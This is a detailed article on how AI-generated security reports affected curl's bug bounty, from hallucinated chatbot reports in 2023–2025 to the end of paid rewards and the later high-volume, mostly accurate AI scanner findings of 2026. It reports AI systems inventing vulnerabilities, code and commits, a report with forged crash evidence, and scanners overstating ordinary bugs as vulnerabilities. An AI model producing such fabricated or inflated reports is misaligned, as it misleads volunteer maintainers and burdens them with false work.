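# AI-generated vulnerability reports in open source: Daniel Stenberg and the curl bug bounty

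## How curl receives vulnerability reports, and the first ones written by AI

curl is a free, open-source tool for transferring data over networks. It comes with a code library, libcurl, that other programs build in, so when a phone app fetches a file or a car downloads an update, curl is often doing the fetching. The Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads its development, and he has worked on it full time since 2019, as he writes in *The pressure*. Slides by Stenberg trace the code back to November 1996 and 100 lines. It has since grown to about 180,000 lines by 1,400 authors, with one full-time employee. Stenberg estimates that the world holds up to 30 billion installations, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

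The maintainers of an open-source project look after it and decide what goes into it, often without pay. In late 2023, people began sending curl's maintainers security reports written wholly or partly by chatbots. Many were false, and someone had to spend time checking them. Stenberg complained about them publicly for two years. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. By that autumn, most reports were accurate, and the problem was that there were too many of them.

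### The bounty

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting genuine security flaws. Stenberg announced one for curl on 22 April 2019, in a mailing-list message titled *the curl hackerone bug bounty* (2019), after an earlier attempt had folded within months. The new programme used the platform of HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for many clients. curl rated the severity of flaws as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL, and the programme offered up to 500 US dollars for a LOW flaw and up to 2,000 for a CRITICAL one.

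Stenberg gave his reasons for the bounty on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Projects compete for security researchers' time, and finding a flaw can take a lot of it, so a project that pays researchers may get more of their attention. Only flaws in released versions qualified. He admitted that someone could spot a mistake in unreleased code, keep quiet until it shipped and then claim the money, but he chose to trust that few people would.

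The curl bug bounty attracted junk reports from the start. Stenberg wrote in *Report from the curl bounty program* (2019) that the project received 19 reports in the first month, and that several were variations on the same two findings, from people who seemed to run ready-made scripts against any project that appeared on HackerOne.

For the first two and a half years curl paid the rewards out of donations, almost 17,000 dollars in all. Then the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that raises money from companies, took over the payments. In *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021) Stenberg said that earlier schemes had failed partly because outsiders controlled them, and that this time curl's own security team would remain the "sole arbiters" of what counted as a vulnerability. Rewards rose, and by autumn 2024 they were roughly 500 dollars for LOW, 2,500 for MEDIUM and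 almost 5,000 for HIGH, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. The project itself received a 20% share for each bounty, but nobody paid for the hours spent refuting wrong reports.

### From submission to CVE

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handles a vulnerability report. The reporter files it on HackerOne, where only the reporter and the curl security team can see it. The team has seven members, all experienced curl maintainers, and on average one of them replies within the hour. The team then does triage, a first examination to decide whether the report is real and how serious it is. Members read the code, try any reproducer (a script or program that triggers the flaw) and question the reporter. Triage takes anywhere from hours to several days and usually involves several members.

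Triage has three possible outcomes. If the team finds a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use to harm users, it accepts the report. If it finds an ordinary bug, it marks the report "informative" and moves the discussion to the public bug tracker. If it finds neither, it closes the report as "not applicable", which lowers the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne and gives some reporters a reason to argue for "informative" instead.

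If the flaw is a vulnerability, the team agrees on its severity with the reporter and works out a first patch. Researchers usually rate their own findings several degrees more severe than the team does, and the team sometimes overrules them. The team adds a fix for a LOW or MEDIUM flaw to the public code like any other change, without mentioning security, and the fix gets some testing before the next release, at most eight weeks away. The team keeps a fix for a more severe flaw private until about 48 hours before the release, so that attackers have little time to study it.

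The team then writes an advisory that names the affected versions and the exact code changes that introduced and repaired the flaw. It also assigns a CVE, an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; curl has the authority to issue these itself. About a week ahead it privately warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day the team publishes the advisory and the original report together, and under the bounty the reporter could then claim the reward. (Most reports no longer take this private route: on 26 October 2026, as Stenberg explained on daniel.haxx.se, curl began to handle LOW and MEDIUM reports in public.)

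### "Just a bug"

It is often hard to decide whether a bug is a security vulnerability, even when everyone agrees about what the code does. Stenberg describes one such case in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022). On 24 March 2022, a researcher reported a fault in how libcurl handled MQTT, a messaging protocol common among connected devices. If a server closed the connection in the middle of a message, libcurl treated the connection as still open and kept trying to read from it as fast as the processor allowed. A malicious server could easily trigger this loop, which never stopped under default settings.

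The researcher called the flaw a denial-of-service vulnerability, and Stenberg could see why. But any server can stop sending data and leave a transfer hanging forever, so an application without a time limit is already exposed to that risk. A time limit would also end the loop. A very fast, legitimate transfer can keep the processor just as busy for a while. Stenberg concluded that the flaw would hurt practically no existing user and ruled it "just a bug", though a terribly annoying one. The researcher disagreed. The project fixed the bug publicly, for the next release.

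Less than seven weeks later, on 11 May 2022, the project published *CERTINFO never-ending busy-loop* (2022), an advisory for another endless loop that a malicious server could trigger while libcurl was collecting details of the server's security certificates. It received a CVE and a severity grade of LOW. The most likely reason for the different verdicts is that the MQTT loop respected a time limit if the application had set one, whereas the advisory classes the certificate loop as one with no reachable exit. curl's disclosure policy now makes a similar distinction. It does not count a busy-loop as a security problem if the loop eventually ends, perhaps because of a timeout, but a never-ending transfer might qualify if it gets round the usual counter-measures.

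A report can therefore describe a bug correctly but be wrong to call it a security vulnerability, which is what the bounty rewards. Judging this requires knowing how applications use curl and what they already have to handle, and little of that is visible in the faulty code. Stenberg also thinks that wrongly classifying a bug as a vulnerability does harm, because it alarms users about something that cannot hurt them.

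### How many reports were real

Most reports failed this test long before chatbots wrote any. The running totals Stenberg has published are very stable. The first row below covers only the two years before it, and the others count all reports since April 2019.

| Date of count | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) | not given | not given |
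| January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Autumn 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |

The last row comes from a tally that Stenberg posted under his username, bagder. Recent changes appear slowly in running totals. Between the autumn 2024 and April 2025 counts, curl received 43 reports and confirmed five, or 12%. Stenberg later put the confirmed rate for 2025 below 5%.

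A small group of researchers submitted many of the valid reports. By autumn 2024 the bounty had paid for 69 vulnerabilities, 25 of them reported by Harry Sintonen. None was rated CRITICAL, so nobody had won the top prize.

Two in every three reports were invalid, but Stenberg still called the programme an "absolute and undisputed success" as late as autumn 2024. The invalid reports took little effort to produce. Some people ran a scanner on the curl website and reported that it exposed information, although the whole site was already in a public repository. Others searched the source code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. A maintainer could usually dismiss such a report in a few minutes.

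### Two reports from 2023

Stenberg held back from writing about AI until 2 January 2024, when he published *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The post is based on two reports, which he labelled exhibits A and B.

One of the first AI-written reports reached curl in October 2023. Stenberg had warned the public that curl was about to disclose a HIGH severity vulnerability, CVE-2023-38545, and had kept the details secret so that nobody could exploit it before a corrected version was out. The day before the disclosure, a HackerOne user filed *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet* (2023), rated it critical and demanded that curl take the information down. The user had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the vulnerability, and Bard had supplied an explanation, the corrected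 code, and the number and author of the commit (the recorded code change).

Bard had invented almost all of it. Its answer described an integer overflow, a number growing too large for its type, in the function that sets curl's options. Its supposed fix checked whether a timeout value exceeded the largest number its type can hold, which is impossible. The next day, curl's advisory for CVE-2023-38545 and Stenberg's *how i made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) described the real flaw, which was in the code for connecting through a SOCKS5 proxy, an intermediary server. curl can let the proxy look up the destination's address, but it was supposed to do the lookup itself if the host name was too long. When the proxy answered slowly, the code lost that decision partway through and could copy the long name into a piece of memory too small for it.

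A real leak would have been serious because it would have given attackers a head start on users who had not yet updated. But this user had named Bard as the source, so the team quickly saw that the leak was not real and closed the report with little work.

On the morning of 28 December 2023 another user filed Exhibit B, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, which took longer to resolve. WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a client and a server. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, which can let an attacker run their own code. The user pointed to a real line in curl that called `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether the destination has room, and included code that used a safer function instead. The English was good, the user had a decent reputation on HackerOne,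 and Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first report.

Stenberg sent the standard acknowledgement and read the code three times without finding an overflow. Nineteen minutes after the acknowledgement, he asked the reporter where exactly it would occur. He asked several more times, but the reporter kept inventing details. That afternoon he closed the report as not applicable.

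There was nothing to find because no attacker controls the text in question. curl generates it: 16 random bytes, which become 24 characters when encoded, copied into a space of 40, and only after a check that they fit. The reporter's instructions for reproducing the flaw said to supply a value larger than the space, with no word on how anyone could. One of the readers who commented on the post thought `strcpy` a fair thing to flag, since it has caused many real overflows, but noted that nobody had followed the logic of the surrounding code to see whether one could happen here. (curl has since removed the function altogether. In *no strcpy either* (2025) Stenberg calls it a "honey pot" for hallucinated vulnerability claims, and expects no net gain from its absence, because the chatbots will find something else.)

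Stenberg said he was not certain that an LLM had produced the replies, but the signs were strong. One reply began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", as though someone else were relaying the triager's questions. Money is also a doubtful motive, since the bounty did not cover curl's WebSocket code, which was still experimental. The reporter either had not read the rules or wanted something other than the reward.

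### Why a better false report costs more

Stenberg argued, under the heading "Better crap is worse", that false reports take up more of developers' time when they are more plausible. A human has to look at every security report, and the project puts security ahead of nearly everything else, so a report that might be true takes a developer away from fixing bugs or building features. If the report turns out to be false, that work has been delayed without making curl any safer.

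By January 2024, curl had received 274 reports that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs. If each had taken five minutes to handle, the total would have been about 23 hours over nearly five years. At four hours each, it would have been almost 1,100 hours. The share of valid reports would be the same in both cases, so the confirmed rate alone is a poor measure of the burden.

Bad reports used to take less time to handle because they tended to look bad. Writing a convincing one took effort, and people willing to make that effort had often found a real flaw. A chatbot supplies fluent English, technical vocabulary and a proposed fix whether or not a flaw exists. Stenberg compared the senders to email spammers because the burden falls on the recipient. The penalties available to him were weak. A single closed report barely lowers a reporter's reputation score. He could ban a user from the programme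 (he first wrote that HackerOne had no such function, then found it), but a ban doesn't recover the time already spent on the report.

Stenberg's argument in January 2024 was mostly a forecast. It rested on two reports, too few to show a trend, and one of them had wasted hardly any time. Even by April 2025, he had marked only 11 of 520 reports as "AI slop", his term for AI-generated reports that are wrong, misleading or invented, however well they read. That count is probably low, since not everyone who uses a chatbot says so.

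Stenberg saw nothing wrong with reporters using AI to translate or polish their wording, since many of them write in a second language. This made his job harder, because he could not reject a report merely for sounding like a chatbot. He suspected that maintainers would start rejecting such reports anyway as the volume grew, and thought that would be unfortunate for people who used AI honestly.

He was also convinced that AI tools would appear that could find real security problems at least some of the time, though he had yet to see a good example. He suspected that adding even a tiny human check would greatly improve their results, and that this would remain true for a long time. He expected more rubbish reports in the near future.

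## The flood of 2025 and the end of paid rewards

Stenberg wrote "I've had it" and announced two rules in a LinkedIn post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog on 6 May 2025. Anyone who filed a report with curl on HackerOne now had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission, and those who said yes could expect a string of questions to check that a thinking person was involved. The team would also instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop.

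"We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a server more requests than it can answer, which blocks ordinary visitors. The comparison fits the burden on curl, but a DDoS attacker intends the damage, and Stenberg wrote two months later that many of the reporters seemed to think they were helping. He also wrote that he would have liked to bill them for the wasted time. At that point, he said, curl had yet to see one valid security report done with AI help, though it received one in August.

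Neither rule worked for long. In *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne*, the software engineer Hasnain Lakhani recalls asking under the post what Stenberg would do when people lied, and predicting "an arms race". According to Brockmeier, reporters answered the AI question honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting that they had used AI. A banned user could open a new account the next day.

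### A crash that never happened

On 4 May 2025, within days of the LinkedIn post, the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) sent curl report 3125832, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. The user claimed to have found a new way to attack curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP/3 runs many transfers, called streams, over one connection. A malicious server would tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it, and might let the attacker run their own code.

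The submission looked professional. It had numbered chapters, a patch for a real HTTP/3 library called aioquic, a script for the malicious server and a rule that network defenders could use to detect the attack. It also included a session from GDB, a debugger that lets developers pause a program and inspect its memory. In the session, curl crashed inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and one of the processor's registers held the value 4141414141414141. The hexadecimal code for the letter A is 41, and the script sent curl long runs of that letter, so the value would have meant that the attacker's data had got into the processor, which is about the best evidence a triager could get.

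The function does not exist, so curl could not have crashed in it, and no debugger could have stopped there. Stenberg used the report as his example of slop at the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, where his slides listed the function, the debugger session, the crash and the register contents as false. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides for a talk that October, repeats the list word for word, so its example is almost certainly the same report. The report's premise was also out of date, because HTTP/2 let one stream depend on another but the published HTTP/3 standard does not.

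Harry Sintonen, who had earned more curl bounties than anyone else, explained in a post what was wrong with the report. The patch modified code that was not in the library, so nobody could apply it and run the attack. It labelled the two versions of the file 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders. Sintonen wrote that when a project objects, the reporter refers it to some older or newer version and cites commits that don't exist. A maintainer who can't reproduce the crash therefore can't be sure the report is false, because they may have the wrong version. An expert will find the contradictions, but this takes time. Stenberg admitted at FOSDEM that he had "wasted far too much time" on this report.

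Sintonen also inferred a motive from the activity on the user's public HackerOne profile. He thought some organisations had paid for reports of this kind because a bounty costs less than hiring an expert to check them. He did not show that any particular paid report was false, but his theory would explain why someone bothered to invent so much detail.

The WebSocket report of December 2023 had proved baseless when Stenberg asked how the overflow could happen. The later report already included an answer, supported by forged evidence. Requiring a reproducer with every report would not have stopped it, because someone would still have had to run the reproducer.

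### The hours

On 14 July 2025, Stenberg published figures for the year so far in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). curl was receiving about two security reports a week. Around 20% were AI slop, and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

At that rate curl had received some 55 reports since January, of which about 11 were recognisable slop and perhaps three were real vulnerabilities. Some of the remaining 40 or so would have described ordinary bugs, which had made up a fifth of all reports in earlier years. If that share held, roughly 30 reports, more than half the total, were wrong but not obviously machine-made. Stenberg called these "human slop". He suspected that AI was behind many of them too, but he could not tell, and the work was the same either way. Some were surely honest mistakes. On curl's mailing list that day, the developer Demi Marie Obenour (2025), in *rethink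 the bug-bounty?*, mentioned having reported a few issues that turned out not to be security issues, usually because of a legitimate disagreement about what counts as one.

Two reports a week amounted to a flood because each one took so long to review. Stenberg wrote that three or four of the security team's seven members looked at every report, each spending perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes as long as three hours. One report thus took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. The team received eight in the week before the post, which makes 12 to 96 person-hours.

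The true figure was probably much nearer 12 hours, since 96 would require four people to spend three hours each on every report. But even 12 hours was a lot for this team. Stenberg worked on curl full time and could lose three hours and still have time for other work, but his colleagues could not, and some might have only three hours a week for curl. If seven people shared eight reports evenly, with three or four people on each, everyone would review about four. At half an hour per report, that would take two of the three hours.

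As the share of reports confirmed as real fell, the time spent reviewing reports for each real vulnerability multiplied. The table uses Stenberg's estimates of time per report, with valid and invalid reports counted as taking equally long.

| | 15% confirmed (earlier years) | 5% confirmed (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read per real vulnerability | about 7 | 20 |
| Person-hours per real vulnerability, at 1.5 per report | 10 | 30 |
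| Person-hours per real vulnerability, at 12 per report | 80 | 240 |

The second half of the year was busier. curl received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly mail *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*. At the usual 15%, the 86 reports of 2024 would have contained about 13 vulnerabilities. At a rate below 5%, the 181 reports of 2025 contained nine at most. Most of the fall in the rate comes from the extra volume, since 13 vulnerabilities among 181 reports would have been only 7%.

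In the July post, Stenberg suggested that the project might drop the rewards, but he thought some highly skilled researchers would then lose interest. He also thought the change would not deter reporters who sincerely believed their chatbot, because money was not their only motive. The team agreed to wait a few months, and HackerOne gave it little help in the meantime. In *A future off HackerOne?* (2025), Stenberg complained that the platform had no setting to turn away users with a poor reputation and that the company did not seem very willing to work on the problem.

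### Hundreds of real bugs

On 11 August 2025, curl received a report from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for unknown vulnerabilities. The report was correct, and the flaw became CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg called it the first report to curl in which AI seemed to have accurately identified a security problem, though he did not know how much of the work people had done.

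In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher new to the project, reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for logging in to FTP file servers with Kerberos. The report was accurate, but the surrounding code was so broken that nobody could reach the flaw. The feature had not worked at all for about a year, and the project deleted it.

Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 further suspected problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, a commercial AI tool that looks for mistakes in source code. Willison quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings" after he had fixed 22, with more than twice as many still to go through. The list led to about 50 fixes, and Rogers followed it with lists of 47 and 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI tool, sent about 20 issues and a separate report that the team confirmed as a vulnerability.

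Most of the findings were small: mixed-up variables, memory that curl failed to release, errors that it logged and then ignored. Some would have mattered to the people they affected. In *Retrospective*, Rogers describes how curl could cut a file short without reporting an error when someone resumed an interrupted upload over SFTP, a secure file-transfer protocol. Another flaw involved TFTP, a very simple transfer protocol. Its specification requires the client to keep using the server port that sent the first reply, but curl did not check the port, so someone on the same network could have inserted their own data into a download. ZeroPath found this by comparing the code with the protocol's requirements. Rogers doubted that any human reviewer would read the specification for every component of curl.

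curl's developers had for years run every analysis tool they could get on the code, and had fixed everything those tools flagged. Stenberg thought the new ones found so much more mainly because they could read all of it. A traditional analyser has to build the program first, and curl can be built in countless combinations for different systems and libraries, so some parts had hardly ever been analysed. The AI tools need no build. They also compare code with its comments, and look at how curl uses other people's libraries.

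He still called this evolution, not revolution, because curl releases normally included several hundred bug fixes anyway. Most of what the tools flagged led to no fix. By mid-October the maintainers had reviewed 809 suspected issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15%, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That is about 120 bugs, though Rogers put the number at around 150. Rogers said Stenberg had told him that only about a fifth of ZeroPath's findings were false positives. Many of the others were correct but too minor to fix.

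The maintainers probably welcomed these lists because each item took so little time to check. The success rate can't explain it, since 15 per cent of the items were bugs, while the same share of bounty reports used to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of the work on the first list and finished it within a couple of days. Even if both had worked three ten-hour days, that would be 18 minutes of one person's time per item, against at least an hour and a half for a report on HackerOne. Each item named the place in the code and gave a short reason. Nobody insisted that an item was critical or argued when the maintainers dismissed it. Rogers also reviewed the tool's analysis before sending anything, according to *cURL removes bug bounties*, an article in the Swedish electronics publication Elektroniktidningen.

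By December, reporters were using AI for good reports as well as bad ones. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, while two of that week's six new reports were plainly slop. In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, he wrote that reporters now almost always used AI, and that it nearly always made their reports longer than necessary. One ran to 736 lines. The project received nine reports that week, of which one was real.

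### Why curl stopped paying

On 14 January 2026 Stenberg proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation. Seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours at the start of that week. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that some described real bugs and took quite some time to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. curl had already received 20 reports that year, arriving at well over twice the daily rate of 2025.

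The bounty ended on 31 January. Over almost seven years it had paid 101,020 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about 1,160 dollars each. Stenberg was proud of that record, but he hoped that ending the rewards would save the team time. It saved curl no money, since the Internet Bug Bounty was paying the rewards. He also told people to send reports to GitHub instead of HackerOne, an arrangement that lasted a month.

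Stenberg gave three reasons on daniel.haxx.se for ending the bounty: the AI slop, the declining quality of reports that were not obviously slop, and the attitude of reporters. The first two may well be the same problem, since he presumed that AI had also misled the people who sent the less obvious reports and that they hid it better. He had come to dislike that reporters tried hard to argue that their finding was critical but rarely wrote a fix or helped to improve curl in any other way. The bounty encouraged this attitude because it paid nothing for a fix, but by then paid up to 10,000 dollars for a CRITICAL flaw. Stenberg thought this was why every report claimed to have found one.

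He also considered an explanation unrelated to AI, that researchers had found the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years and the remaining ones were harder to find. This may account for some of the decline, but it doesn't explain why the number of reports doubled. It also doesn't fit very well with what happened in the autumn, when new tools found more than a hundred previously missed bugs, though few were vulnerabilities.

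HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties on its platform, including the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node, which runs JavaScript on servers. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to the others had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, but the other projects paid too, so money alone cannot explain why curl fared worse. Perhaps curl's fame drew people, or perhaps its C code is full of patterns that chatbots readily flag as dangerous, as the `strcpy` reports suggest. Stenberg left the question open. Ending the rewards could still work, since a reward might be necessary to attract slop even if it isn't sufficient, but the comparison makes success less certain than if every paying project had seen the same rise.

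When a Mastodon user doubted that ending the rewards would stop the slop, Stenberg replied that nothing could, but that removing "a strong incentive" might slow it down, according to *curl*, a German news report from heise online.

### Good researchers without pay

A bounty hunter who writes as AMR on the blog of Bugcrowd, a company that sells bounty programmes, protested that curl had just lost one of its best defences. The worry is reasonable, since curl had set up the bounty to get researchers to spend time on the project. AMR blamed lazy hackers more than Stenberg.

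Rogers, who had a full-time job at a cryptocurrency firm, told Elektroniktidningen that he would have ended the bounty long ago. He said that anyone able to find a critical vulnerability in curl would do it for the fame, and that 10,000 dollars is not much to such a person. He also argued that small bounties attract so many weak reports because a reward worth a lunch in Sweden can be a great deal of money in a poor country. That is equally a reason to keep paying, since a skilled researcher in a poor country loses the most when the money goes and is the least able to work for fame.

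HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack, a technology news site, that there were ways to limit AI-generated reports without ending bounties. He conceded that these would be harder for open-source projects to use, because such projects have few resources and want to stay open to everyone. Stenberg had the same objection to charging an entry fee.

### Ridicule

Stenberg kept one deterrent, a warning in curl's security.txt, the small file many websites publish to tell researchers how to report a flaw. Solar Designer (2026) copied curl's file to a security mailing list on 25 January 2026, in *Vulnerability management and Open Source*. In the file, the project offered gratitude but no money, and said it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time on "crap reports".

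Stenberg had been making fun of the worst reports on Mastodon for some time. That January one of his targets complained to him at length that he had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias used in one report. He defended the mockery as one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw they don't understand and cannot reproduce. At FOSDEM he said that shaming had worked to some degree but had not stopped the reports.

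Mockery is too indiscriminate if most of its targets were sincere. A professional who fakes evidence can discard the alias and start again, while a beginner who trusted a chatbot may take the mockery to heart. The conversation reminded Stenberg that AI had misled many of these reporters, who were ordinary people and might learn from the experience. He told himself to show restraint because the next reporter could be a teenager who had made a single mistake.

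## After the rewards: fewer false reports, more work

In February 2026, the first month without rewards, curl received far fewer reports. Stenberg did not know why. Curl had also moved its security reports to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, when it ended the bounty. The people who used to send slop might have lost interest or might not have found the new address yet.

The security team soon regretted moving to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg listed 15 faults in GitHub's reporting system. The team could not publish reports it had rejected, write comments that the reporter could not see, or enter its own CVE numbers. GitHub had no labels for marking reports as AI slop, so the team could not easily count them. GitHub also emailed the full text of every report, which risked leaking a flaw before curl had fixed it. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without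 rewards. Stenberg wondered whether the return would let the slop back in.

### Twice the reports, six times the vulnerabilities

The number of reports rose again, but the slop did not return, so GitHub was probably not the reason it had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI help. The team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as before the surge in slop.

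On 26 May, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The last column of this table shows what a full year at one report a day would bring.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, at the spring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 86 | 181 | about 365 |
| Confirmed rate | about 15% | below 5% | 15–16% |
| Vulnerabilities per year | about 13 | 9 at most | about 57 |

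The real total was higher. By 18 September curl had published 45 CVEs that year, according to *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, and it published 24 more in October. Another 19 were waiting for the 9 December release when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. That would make 88 for the year, about half as many as curl had published in all previous years.

Many reports were still wrong. About 43% of reports in 2026 were ordinary bugs, a much larger share than before. If 15–16% were vulnerabilities, some 40% were neither, or about 150 a year at one report a day. The number was probably a little lower in 2025. But few of these reports were invented. Some were duplicates, since people using similar tools find the same flaws. Others described odd behavior in curl that the manual already warned about. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg calls this a common theme.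 A maintainer can answer such a report by pointing to the documentation.

Stenberg is convinced that the wave will end, though he can't say whether that will take six months or four years. In *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* he suggested watching the age of newly reported flaws, which should drop sharply once the tools have found the old ones. That had not happened by June, when the median flaw was more than six years old and one had been in curl since March 2001.

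### Why a true report takes longer

When the team decides that a report is false, it explains why and closes it, but a true report leaves most of the work still to do, from the patch to the advisory. curl also maintains three older versions for users who don't want to upgrade, and Stenberg has to adapt the fixes to those. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* that this took 55 separate patches for the October release. Each batch of fixes also attracts new reports, because people run their AI tools over the changes to look for similar mistakes nearby.

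Reproducers used to be hard to write, but with AI a reporter can now get a good one in a prompt or two, so the team spends less time wondering whether a flaw exists. The reports are still far too long. Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, partly to check that they understand the problem. Very few reporters contribute a fix, as he noted again in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

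By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports. He already worked 50-hour weeks, with more hours late at night, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked. He feared for his colleagues too. The team had to clear reports about as fast as they arrived to keep the backlog from growing, and he found a list of possible security holes that nobody had looked at a mental burden. He admitted that the team could ignore the reports, but it felt responsible for software that runs on nearly every device in the world.

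Stenberg took some comfort in how rarely anyone found anything terrible. As of May, curl had not published a HIGH severity flaw since October 2023.

### Five findings, then 45

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public straight away. Anthropic offered access to some open-source projects, including curl. Stenberg accepted but never received access, and someone else eventually scanned curl with Mythos for him. He describes the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

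The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Its report of 6 May listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false.

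Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". One scan of one project is weak evidence for that, as he partly acknowledged. Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl, so the easier bugs were gone before Mythos scanned the code. He still thought highly of AI analysers in general.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts that curl accepted six of them as LOW-severity vulnerabilities within days. Fort works for Aisle and was advertising its product, but curl's own team had judged the findings. One tool's failure to find vulnerabilities is evidently a poor sign that the code has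 none.

Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the worst flaw in curl for years, CVE-2026-92392. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for checking important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains how an attack would work. It begins when someone uploads a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, which can run many transfers over one connection:

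1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
2. libcurl ends the transfer but mistakenly keeps a pointer to the transfer's record in memory.
3. The application sees that the transfer has failed and frees the memory that held the record.
4. As libcurl shuts down, it follows the old pointer and downloads data from the server into that same memory. It also sends the server a request that reveals some of the memory addresses in use, which the attacker needs to know.
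5. The new data replaces an address that tells libcurl which code to run next, and libcurl runs the attacker's code.

A real attack would be very difficult because the upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the required memory layout differs from system to system, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. The most likely result is a crash, so the team rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL. It was only the third HIGH flaw curl had published since 2021. The report included a complete test environment in which the team could watch the attack succeed. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October.

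Aisle reported that it had found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published that day. Stenberg (2026) confirmed in *A curl audit by Aisle* that this brought its total to 35 CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or individual had ever found in curl. He praised the accuracy of its findings and the skilled people behind them. One was Joshua Rogers, who had sent curl the long lists of bugs in 2025 and now worked for Aisle.

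Since OSS Scanner had found the HIGH flaw, Stenberg thought it would be useful to sign curl up for regular scans. On 5 November an automated mail arrived, announcing 45 vulnerabilities, of which it rated one MEDIUM and the rest LOW. He gave the team's verdicts on daniel.haxx.se on 18 November:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all LOW) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
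| Backwards | 1 |

The backwards finding recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour. A maintainer who made the change without checking it would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

The five confirmed findings are 11% of the total, less than the 15–16% of the spring, but the team had since become stricter about rating findings LOW and classed more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 bugs might therefore have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Of the 45 findings, 41 needed a fix, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He thought the reports were of high quality but presented bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Most described problems that no user had ever run into. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Another 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, all rated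 LOW, and the team put them off until after the release.

Maintainers have to respond more urgently to a finding reported as a vulnerability than to one reported as a bug. In September, Aisle sent curl 160 problems, many with patches, and expressly said they were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that most were real. According to *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, they chose which ones to fix and in what order, with no deadline. The 36 ordinary bugs from OSS Scanner were probably similar, but they had been reported as vulnerabilities, so the team had to assess each one promptly.

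### A month without reports

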